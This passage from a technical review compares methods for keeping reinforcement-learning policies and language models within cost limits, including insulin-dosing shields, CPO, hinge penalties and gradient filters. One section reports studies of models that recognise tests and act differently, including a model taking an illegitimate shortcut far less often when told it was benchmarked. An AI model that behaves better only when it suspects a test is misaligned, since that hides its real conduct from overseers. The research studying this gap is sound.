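With PPO-Lagrangian, the time outside the safe range rose from about 3.5 to 6 hours a day. Kwon and colleagues give two example targets for training, a risk index below 5 and more than 80 percent of time in range. Every algorithm except PCPO met both targets on the training patient, and none met either on the new patients. PCPO's results barely changed because it had never learned to control glucose. The three multiplier methods lost slightly less time in range than the other four working methods, but the differences are small compared with the variation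 between training runs.

Some of the decline may be due to episode length instead. Training episodes lasted one simulated day and test episodes seven, so small errors had longer to build up. The study also scored clinical outcomes instead of the cost that the algorithms had limited. That cost covers the next two hours and includes penalties for intervening too often. Kwon and colleagues report that it correlates with the risk index, but a policy could stay within its cost limit while its clinical outcomes got worse, or exceed the limit while they improved. The results therefore show that safety declined, but not how often the policies exceeded the limit used in training.

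Training on one patient is also an extreme case. Training on many different patients would probably narrow the gap, because the average cost would then include patients who respond strongly to insulin. But an average can still hide serious harm to a few patients.

### Checking actions at run time

Kwon and colleagues then added a *shield*, software that checks the policy's recommendations before the patient receives them. The shield works as follows.

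1. It takes the insulin doses that the policy considers most likely and pairs each with every possible meal size.
2. A separate network predicts the patient's glucose for each combination. The network adapts to the patient by finding the mixture of learned glucose patterns that best fits recent readings.
3. The shield lowers the probability of any combination that it expects to take glucose below 80 mg/dL or too close to the upper limit of 180.
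4. If glucose is already below 60, the shield blocks insulin and recommends emergency carbohydrates.

Unlike a multiplier fixed at the end of training, the shield can react to a patient who differs from the one in training. The table shows how many percentage points the shield added to time in range, with the change in glucose variability in parentheses. Variability is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, so a negative change is an improvement.

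| Algorithm | Type 1, pump | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 (−3.2) | +14.2 (−5.5) | +4.5 (+4.4) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 (−0.4) | +4.1 (−0.8) | +0.7 (+5.5) |
| RCPO | +6.9 (−3.9) | +12.7 (−0.8) | +0.9 (+5.0) |
| CUP | −0.2 (−0.7) | +4.2 (+0.5) | +3.7 (−3.9) |
| PCPO | −0.1 (−3.6) | +2.0 (−0.1) | +2.9 (−0.5) |

With the shield, PPO-Lagrangian kept glucose in range 87 percent of the time on average across the three types of diabetes, about the same as on its training patients without the shield. But for type 2 patients without a pump, the shield made glucose more variable under all three multiplier methods. That variability can itself be harmful, and time in range doesn't measure it.

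The shield did little for PCPO because it chooses among the actions a policy is already likely to take, and nearly all of PCPO's likely actions were poor. A simpler shield with fixed rules sometimes did better with such weak policies but did worse with most others, and it often left patients worse off than no shield. It would give a large insulin dose for high glucose, cause low glucose, then recommend food to correct it, which started the cycle again.

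Kwon and colleagues prove that if the network rarely overestimates glucose by more than a given margin, an action the shield permits will rarely lead to dangerously low glucose. However, the working shield only makes risky actions less likely, so the policy can still choose one. It also turns its predictions off when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors there led to repeated, unnecessary corrections. Kwon and colleagues add that unreported meals or sudden stress could make the predictions wrong, and that real use would require clinical testing.

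### Training the model again

Developers often keep training a model after its safety training, to teach it a new task or adapt it to a customer. If the new training has no cost term, it does not directly preserve the earlier limit.

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) measured the loss in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. The researchers trained a policy that was safe on one layout, trained it further on a second, and tested it again on the first. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) is a standard method that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier task. The table gives averages over ten runs for Frozen Lake.

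| Further training | Dangerous states with a safe action | Safe episodes | Success on new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary PPO | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| PPO with EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After ordinary training, the policy chose a safe action in 88 percent of the states where a wrong move could be fatal, yet only 10 percent of its episodes were safe, apparently because its mistakes were on the route it took. In Poisoned Apple, the policy chose an unsafe action in 7 percent of the dangerous states after ordinary training, but every episode was safe because it did not reach those states. A different starting position could have led it into them.

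SafeAdapt prevents the loss by limiting how far each weight can move. Before the new training starts, it calculates a range for each weight. Any combination of values within these ranges still leads to a safe action in every dangerous state. After each update, it moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

To calculate the ranges, SafeAdapt needs a test for safe behaviour that varies smoothly with the weights, so it adds up the probabilities of the safe actions in a state. If there are m safe actions and their total exceeds m/(m + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(m + 1). The unsafe actions together have a probability below 1/(m + 1), so the most likely action is safe.

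This certificate requires a complete list of dangerous states and unsafe actions, and an agent that always takes its most likely action. A language model normally samples its responses, and nobody can list every dangerous conversation. The certificate also covers only the old task, so the policy may still be unsafe on the new one. On larger Frozen Lake grids, the restriction began to reduce success on the new layout. The experiments show how further training can undo safe behaviour in general, but none of the original policies used a multiplier.

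For language models, Entesari and Fazlyab's film-review experiment gives some evidence of the same loss, since harmful responses became more common when no constraint protected the earlier behaviour. But half of the new training examples were harmful, so the experiment does not show how much safety a model would lose when a customer trains it on harmless data. In either case, the developer has to repeat the safety test after the update, because the earlier results are for the old model.

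### A budget that the policy can read

A policy can also adapt without any change to its weights if it takes its own history as input. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained policies to do this under a cost limit. The network's input includes the states, actions, rewards and costs of earlier episodes, and how much cost the current episode may still incur. The user can set this amount to any budget at the start of an episode.

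Their method, SCARED, uses λ only while training on a varied set of tasks. One λ covers all the episodes in a task, and the penalty applies only to cost above the budget:

total reward − λ × (sum of each episode's excess cost)

An episode below the limit has an excess of zero, so the exact value of λ matters less than in the ordinary Lagrangian. In the assistant example, maximising 12x − x² − λ max(0, x − 2) gives x = 2 for every λ of 8 or more, because raising λ no longer discourages harm within the limit. λ rises or falls according to the most harmful episode, so a low-harm episode cannot offset it.

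One test used a dark grid in which the agent could see its own position but neither the goal nor the obstacles. A nine-by-nine grid might contain 25 obstacles, each with a cost of 1. The obstacles and the goal tended to be near the centre, where the agent started, in training, but near the edge in the test. Moeini and colleagues ran a similar test with simulated robots, and another in which robots had to run at speeds they had not trained on.

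In all of these tests, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell from one episode to the next, with no change to the weights. When the user set a larger budget, the policy took more risks and earned more reward. The highest cost in any episode stayed close to the budget, and nearly all episodes were within it.

Two older methods that update the weights for each new task did not respond to the budget. Training a network to imitate the learning histories of PPO-Lagrangian agents was not enough to reproduce their control of cost. The network did fairly well on the grid, but its costs did not fall on the robot navigation tasks, and on a running task with the Ant robot they rose as the reward fell.

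SCARED's main limitation is that it needs to receive the cost of its actions during deployment. In the dark grid, the agent locates obstacles by running into them, which would be unacceptable if each obstacle were a person. Moeini and colleagues prove that training can stop only at policies that are optimal within the budget, but the proof assumes exact optimisation and a zero duality gap. The proof also applies to the tasks the policy is optimised on, so the evidence for safety on new tasks comes from the experiments. The researchers caution that the method does not remove the risk from hazards missing from the cost signal.

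### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell a test from real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, note that researchers have seen this ability in a range of models. Models often state that they are in a test and guess what it measures, and they occasionally change their behaviour in response.

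If a model can tell training prompts from real requests, its cost measured in training doesn't establish how safe it is in use. Two models that respond identically to every training prompt have the same measured cost and lead to the same λ, even if they respond differently to real requests. They also get the same results on a held-out test, however large, if its prompts look like the training prompts. Neither enforcing the constraint nor running the test therefore selects for the model that is safer in use.

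Training can push a model to behave worse outside tests if the developer measures cost only on purpose-built safety prompts but rewards helpfulness on realistic tasks. Harmful help would then earn reward on the realistic tasks, and λ would penalise it only in situations that look like tests. Without this split, training does not necessarily push the model that way, because its behaviour outside tests is neither penalised nor rewarded.

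Recognising a test is not unsafe in itself, because a model can do so without changing how it acts. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is.

Evidence on how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. In these situations, an agent on a long task met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, so these tests exaggerated the problem. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results considerably. Correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

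A small experiment on a newer model found a change in the more worrying direction, with less misbehaviour when the model was told it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an environment that tempts an agent to take an illegitimate shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. If a developer had set a limit of 10 percent, Fable 5.2 would have met it with the added line and had a rate more than three times as high as the limit without it.

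peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers one environment. It may also be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's results, because the added line hinted at what the test measured as well as revealing that it was a test.

In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for signs in the model's internal activity that it treated a situation as a test and let this shape a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether recognising a test made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a developer cannot correct its measurement of the constrained behaviour for the effect of test recognition.

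### When a limit does carry over

If only the mix of situations changes, a developer can calculate how much protection a limit gives. Suppose costs are never negative, the model responds to each situation as it did in training, and no situation is more than k times as common in use as in training. Then

average cost in use ≤ k × average cost in training

In the earlier example, sensitive prompts became twice as common, which could have raised the average from 2 to at most 4. It rose to 3. To guarantee an average of no more than 2 after any such doubling, the developer would have to train to a limit of 1.

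Separate limits for routine and sensitive prompts would hold for any mix of the two, as long as the prompts within each group stayed similar to those in training. A limit on CVaR, the average cost of the worst cases, also protects against changes in how common each case is. If the worst 10 percent of training cases have an average cost of no more than 2, the overall average stays within 2 under any change that makes no case more than ten times as common, because the most harmful such change would fill deployment entirely with those worst cases. None of these bounds covers a situation that never appeared in training, since its frequency would have increased by an infinite factor.

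The effect of changes in how the environment responds is harder to bound, because each altered step leads to different later states. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and the next-state probabilities differ from those in training by a total variation distance of 0.001, meaning that no event's probability changes by more than 0.001. Standard bounds allow the expected total cost to change by up to 9.9, so a policy with a cost of 25 in training, exactly at its limit, could reach almost 35 in deployment. The differences between patients in the diabetes study were probably far larger, so such a bound would give no useful assurance there.

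Testing in new environments gives better evidence, provided the developer measures the amount of testing by the number of environments rather than the number of hours. If a policy kept nine randomly chosen patients safe, it could still be unsafe for up to 28 percent of patients, at 95 percent confidence. Running each test for seven days instead of one would not change that upper bound. Lowering it to 1 percent would take about 300 randomly chosen patients, all of whom the policy kept safe.

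A developer needs measurements from real use to check a model that might recognise artificial tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, along with the limitations of each. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between tests and real use.

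Monitoring can replace part of the feedback that λ gave during training, but it may be getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that tests before release indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Monitoring is also slow to detect rare harms. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and reviewers score a random 1,000 of them. If cost has a standard deviation of 3, a rise in the average from 1.9 to 2.2 would probably be visible within a day or two. A severe failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear in the sample about once every ten days, by which time the model would have produced about 1,000 such failures.

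## Do other ways of enforcing a constraint break it less often?

Some alternatives break the constraint less often, though mostly in tests run by the researchers who designed them. The methods below recalculate the weight on cost at every update, fix it in advance, or correct individual actions. None depends on a multiplier λ that builds up over many rounds, but all rely on estimates of cost and can still exceed the limit when those estimates are wrong.

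### Constrained policy optimisation

An ordinary multiplier reacts to a violation after it has happened. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead restrict each update so that the next policy should stay within the limit. Given the current policy πₖ, their algorithm, CPO, looks for the new policy π that solves this problem:

maximise the average reward advantage

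subject to C(πₖ) + (average cost advantage)/(1 − γ) ≤ d and KL(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

The averages cover the states that πₖ visited and the actions that π would take there. If the current policy's cost is 22 and the limit is 25, the update may raise the cost by an estimated 3 at most. The KL condition defines a *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to πₖ for these estimates to be useful.

The estimates contain an error because the new policy will visit different states. Achiam and colleagues prove that this error cannot push the new policy's cost above

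d + √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the new policy's largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, in any state. The bound is loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140, although the discounted total cannot exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1. A stricter version of the update subtracts the worst-case error from the allowance, which keeps every policy feasible if the first one is. Its steps are very small when γ is close to 1, so the working algorithm does not use it.

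The working algorithm also breaks the assumptions behind the bound. It replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations and estimates everything from a batch of episodes. A final check shrinks the step until the estimated cost is within the limit, but this check uses the same batch, so it cannot catch an underestimate. If no policy in the trust region appears feasible, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step to lower the cost. Achiam and colleagues also create a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost.

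In the tests in "Constrained Policy Optimization" (CPO), simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the constraint cost close to the limit throughout training. A multiplier method with the same trust region usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. With that method, a four-legged robot on one task stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, around round 350. Its cost then spiked because the multiplier, λ, could not rise fast enough. Starting λ at 1,000 prevented violations on the simplest robot but could greatly reduce its reward.

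The Safety Gym results later reversed this ranking. Achiam was also an author of that benchmark, so bias against CPO is unlikely to explain the reversal. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) introduced PCPO, which improves the reward first and then projects the policy back towards the constraint. This is meant to handle cases where no feasible step exists. In the diabetes study, PCPO never learned to control glucose.

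### Lyapunov constraints

A limit on total cost gives little guidance about any single action. *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) converts the limit into a condition on every state, using a *Lyapunov function* that assigns each state a budget for future cost. The starting state's budget must be at most the limit, d. In every state, the present cost plus the discounted average budget of the next state must be no larger than the state's own budget. If a policy meets this condition everywhere, its expected total cost is at most the starting budget, so it stays within the limit on average.

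The method must start from a policy that already satisfies the constraint. Suppose that policy has an expected discounted cost of 15, the limit is 25 and γ is 0.99. The method spreads the spare 10 units evenly across steps, which gives an allowance of (1 − 0.99) × 10 = 0.1 per step. In each state, the new policy may choose actions whose expected future cost is up to 0.1 higher than the old policy's. Over a discounted episode, these allowances add up to at most 0.1/0.01 = 10, so the new policy's cost is at most 25. The next update starts from this new policy.

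Chow and colleagues apply the condition in two ways. The first adjusts the network's weights so that the condition holds on average over sampled states. They show that CPO without its final check is a special case of this method. The second adds a layer to the network that moves each proposed action to the nearest one that meets the condition.

They compared both Lyapunov methods with a Lagrangian method on simulated robots, using ten runs per setting and tuning the starting λ by grid search. The Lagrangian method's cost fluctuated around the limit, while the Lyapunov methods quickly brought the cost below the limit and mostly kept it there. The version that corrects actions often learned faster and violated the limit less than the version that corrects weights. The results are learning curves, so they do not give the share of policies that broke the limit.

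The guarantee requires exact knowledge of future costs, but the algorithm estimates them with a neural network, so Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no provable safety guarantee. In a navigation task with a limit on collision energy, every method ended above the limit, though the Lyapunov methods reached the goal more often. They then ran one of the policies on a 150-kilogram robot, which travelled 500 metres through an office and avoided furniture and people. They did not run the Lagrangian policy on it, so this trial does not compare the two approaches.

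### Penalties that apply only above the limit

The ordinary Lagrangian rewards a policy for being below the limit at the same rate as it penalises one for being above. A *hinge penalty* drops the reward for slack:

R(π) − w × max(0, C(π) − d)

The weight w stays fixed. Mathematicians call this penalty *exact* because, if w is large enough, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward also solves the constrained problem. When the duality gap is zero, each unit of violation can raise the reward by at most the optimal λ, so if w is larger than that, any violation adds more penalty than reward. SCARED's penalty on excess cost uses the same idea.

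With a duality gap, w has to be larger still. In the three-policy example, where the optimal λ was 1, the scores under a hinge penalty are 10 − 5w for A, 3 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest when w exceeds 1.4, so the hinge penalty selects the policy that the multiplier did not.

Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints over fixed penalties, but their criticism covers penalties that apply to every unit of the constrained quantity, and they explicitly exempt penalties on violations. In one of their examples, the goal is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a limit. An ordinary fixed weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and a weight above 1 gives x = 0, which is needlessly strict. A multiplier with proportional control found the right answer at every limit they tested. A hinge penalty can find it too, but for a limit of 0.5 it needs a weight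 above 1.73, three times the multiplier at the solution.

Their accountability argument only partly applies to the hinge. The limit stays visible, but a developer can still relax it by setting the weight too low.

### Does Certifiable Safe RLHF avoid the multiplier?

Pandit and colleagues use a hinge penalty in Certifiable Safe RLHF, along with the new cost model described earlier. They say the method guarantees feasibility without updating a dual variable. Their theorem concerns the best possible policy under the penalty. It states that this policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if

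w ≥ (largest reward)/ε

If rewards can reach 10 and the permitted excess is 0.01, w must be at least 1,000. The proof also assumes that the best feasible policy has a non-negative reward. If rewards can range from −10 to 10, w must be at least 2,000 by the same argument. In practice, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate weight by trying several values.

In their own tests, weights between 3 and 10 moved nearly half of the unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts below the cost model's safety threshold. With a weight of 30, every response scored as safe, but helpfulness fell significantly. They acknowledge that the right weight depends on the task. The method avoids updating λ during training, but the developer may need several training runs to find w.

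Noisy cost estimates make the penalty weight harder to choose. Suppose each batch in the assistant example estimates average harm with a standard error of 0.5. The penalty then applies only in batches that appear to exceed the limit. With w = 10, training would settle at a harm of about 2.3, even though the weight is above the optimal multiplier of 8. A weight of 16 would give a harm of 2, and a weight of 30 would give about 1.7.

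Pandit and colleagues also trained a model with each combination of cost model and training objective. People then judged one response per prompt.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Hinge | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Hinge | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The hinge raised the safe share by 6 percentage points with the old cost model and by 18 with the new one. This is fairly good evidence that the hinge helped in these runs, but each combination had only one trained model. The comparison also didn't hold measured cost equal across methods, so a multiplier with a stricter limit might have narrowed the gap.

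In a larger comparison on 1,172 prompts, people judged the full method more helpful than Safe RLHF 602 times and less helpful 503 times. On harmlessness, it beat stepwise alignment, which trains for helpfulness first and safety second, by only 554 to 509, a difference that could be due to chance.

Pandit and colleagues also used the hinge penalty to select responses after training. For each of 80 prompts, they generated ten responses and picked the one with the highest reward minus hinge penalty. A human expert judged 76 of the selected responses safe, compared with 49 when Safe RLHF's model generated the candidates. The penalty applies to each response separately during selection, so one response's low cost cannot offset another's high cost, as it can in training, where the hinge applies only to the average cost.

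### Filtering each gradient step

Entesari and Fazlyab protect a model's existing safety while it learns a new task. They measure a violation score g on stored safe answers. g is negative when the model is within the limit and positive when it is outside. Each training step follows these rules:

1. The algorithm calculates the step that would improve the new task most.
2. It uses the gradient of g to predict how that step would change g.
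3. If the predicted change is acceptable, the algorithm takes the step unchanged.
4. Otherwise, it makes the smallest correction that brings the predicted change down to the permitted rate, which is −κg.

Therefore, g may rise well inside the limit, but it may not rise at the limit and must fall beyond it. In the experiments, κ was one divided by the learning rate, so the correction is meant to leave g at zero or below after a single step.

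The correction subtracts a multiple of the gradient of g, and that multiple acts as a Lagrange multiplier recalculated at each step. In the assistant example, helpfulness pushes harm up at a rate of 12 − 2x. At the limit of x = 2, the filter has to cancel a push of 8, which is the correct λ. The filter computes this value immediately, whereas the ordinary loop needed several rounds of violations to approach it.

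The guarantee holds for exact gradients and continuous movement. The experiments estimated gradients from batches of only ten stored answers, so the filter could miss a harmful step. They also used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients, so the actual step could differ from the one the filter calculated.

Entesari and Fazlyab tested three models on classifying film reviews (SST-2), sorting news stories (AG News) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Half of the training examples for each task were harmful question-and-answer pairs. The table shows the share of harmful responses to 700 test prompts and accuracy on the new task, averaged over three runs.

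| Model and task | Harmful before | Harmful after, no filter | Harmful after, filter | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, SST-2 | 35% | 55% | 34% | 97% | 96% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, AG News | 35% | 55% | 34% | 89% | 93% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | 35% | 64% | 36% | 63% | 27% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, SST-2 | 55% | 67% | 54% | 98% | 96% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, AG News | 55% | 67% | 54% | 90% | 90% |
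| Qwen-3.5-9B, GSM8K | 55% | 68% | 55% | 30% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 79% | 91% | 78% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AG News | 79% | 92% | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 79% | 89% | 79% | 36% | 27% |

The filter kept harm within about one percentage point of its starting level in all nine settings. It lowered accuracy only slightly on the two classification tasks but more than halved the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics. Two other methods kept that model's harm equally low but reached only about 14 percent accuracy. When the share of harmful training examples on SST-2 rose from 5 to 50 percent, the smaller Qwen model's harm rose only from 31 to 34 percent with the filter, compared with 43 to 55 percent without it.

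The starting levels were poor. Earlier safety training had raised the harmful share from 43 to 55 percent for the larger Qwen model and from 55 to 79 percent for Llama. Because the constraint is set relative to the model's own starting point, it preserved those failures too.

In a direct comparison on the smaller Qwen model, 38 percent of responses were harmful after training on GSM8K with a version that used a multiplier, compared with 30 percent with the filter. The difference was 2 points on AG News, and the multiplier did slightly better on SST-2. The filter's results varied by 2 to 5 points between runs in the main tests, so only the GSM8K difference is larger than that variation. The filter took about twice as long per step as ordinary training.

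### Filtering actions at run time

The methods described so far mostly shape the policy during training. An action filter checks each action the policy selects just before it happens, and it can keep working after deployment. To evaluate an action, the filter needs a model of its consequences.

Checking only the present state is not enough to prevent violations. A robot moving at 2 metres per second that can slow by 1 metre per second each second needs 2 metres to stop. If a wall is 1.5 metres ahead, the robot can no longer avoid a collision, even though it has not hit anything yet.

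*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) therefore checks whether a four-legged robot could still recover. Its filter needs equations for the robot's motion, a backup manoeuvre (here, slowing to a stop), a set of final states in which the robot can remain safe, and laser readings of nearby obstacles. At each step, the filter predicts the robot's state at 20 future times during the backup manoeuvre and checks the distance to obstacles along 120 laser rays for each, 2,400 checks in total. It then combines the results into one safety score. If the policy's command would lower the score too quickly, the filter makes the smallest correction that prevents this.

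The filter is also active during training, and the policy learns from how the filter corrects its commands. In the simulated environments that differed most from training, the robot succeeded in 61.4 percent of runs, compared with 6.2 percent when the training algorithm did not account for how the correction depended on the command. The full method also reached 90 percent success in training with 31 percent less experience than the same learning algorithm without a filter. On two real-world maps, it succeeded in 73.3 and 76.7 percent of runs.

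These success rates measure navigation, so they do not show how often the robot collided. The safety proof covers a simplified model that updates continuously, and it covers the backup manoeuvre only at the 20 chosen times. Delays, sensor errors or movement the model does not predict could still cause a collision.

There are no comparable equations for what a user will do with a language model's answer. A filter on the model's responses would usually depend on a learned judge, which can miss the same harms as a cost model. The diabetes shield was an intermediate case, since it predicted glucose with a learned network that could adapt to each patient.

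### Which failures remain

| Method | Multiplier failures it avoids | Multiplier failures it shares |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | A price that lags behind the policy | Violations from noisy cost estimates; severe failures hidden by an average |
| Lyapunov methods | A lagging price; no guidance for single states | Errors in predicted future cost |
| Hinge penalty | Overshoot from accumulated λ; some duality gaps | A weight that needs tuning; severe failures hidden by an average |
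| Gradient filter | A lagging price | Violations from noisy batches; a safety measure that may miss harm |
| Action filter | No correction after training | Harm that its model or sensors miss |

CPO, the hinge penalty and the gradient filter act only during training, so, like the multiplier, they can't correct the policy when conditions change afterward. A Lyapunov layer can keep correcting actions after training, but it relies on costs learned during training. An action filter adapts better if its model is still accurate under the new conditions.

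When no policy can meet the limit, λ rises steadily, which warns the developer. The alternatives can also lose this warning. With a hinge penalty, the weight is fixed, so training may settle at a steady cost above the limit, as it also can when the weight is too low. A developer can tell these two cases apart by training a policy only to minimize cost and checking whether it meets the limit.
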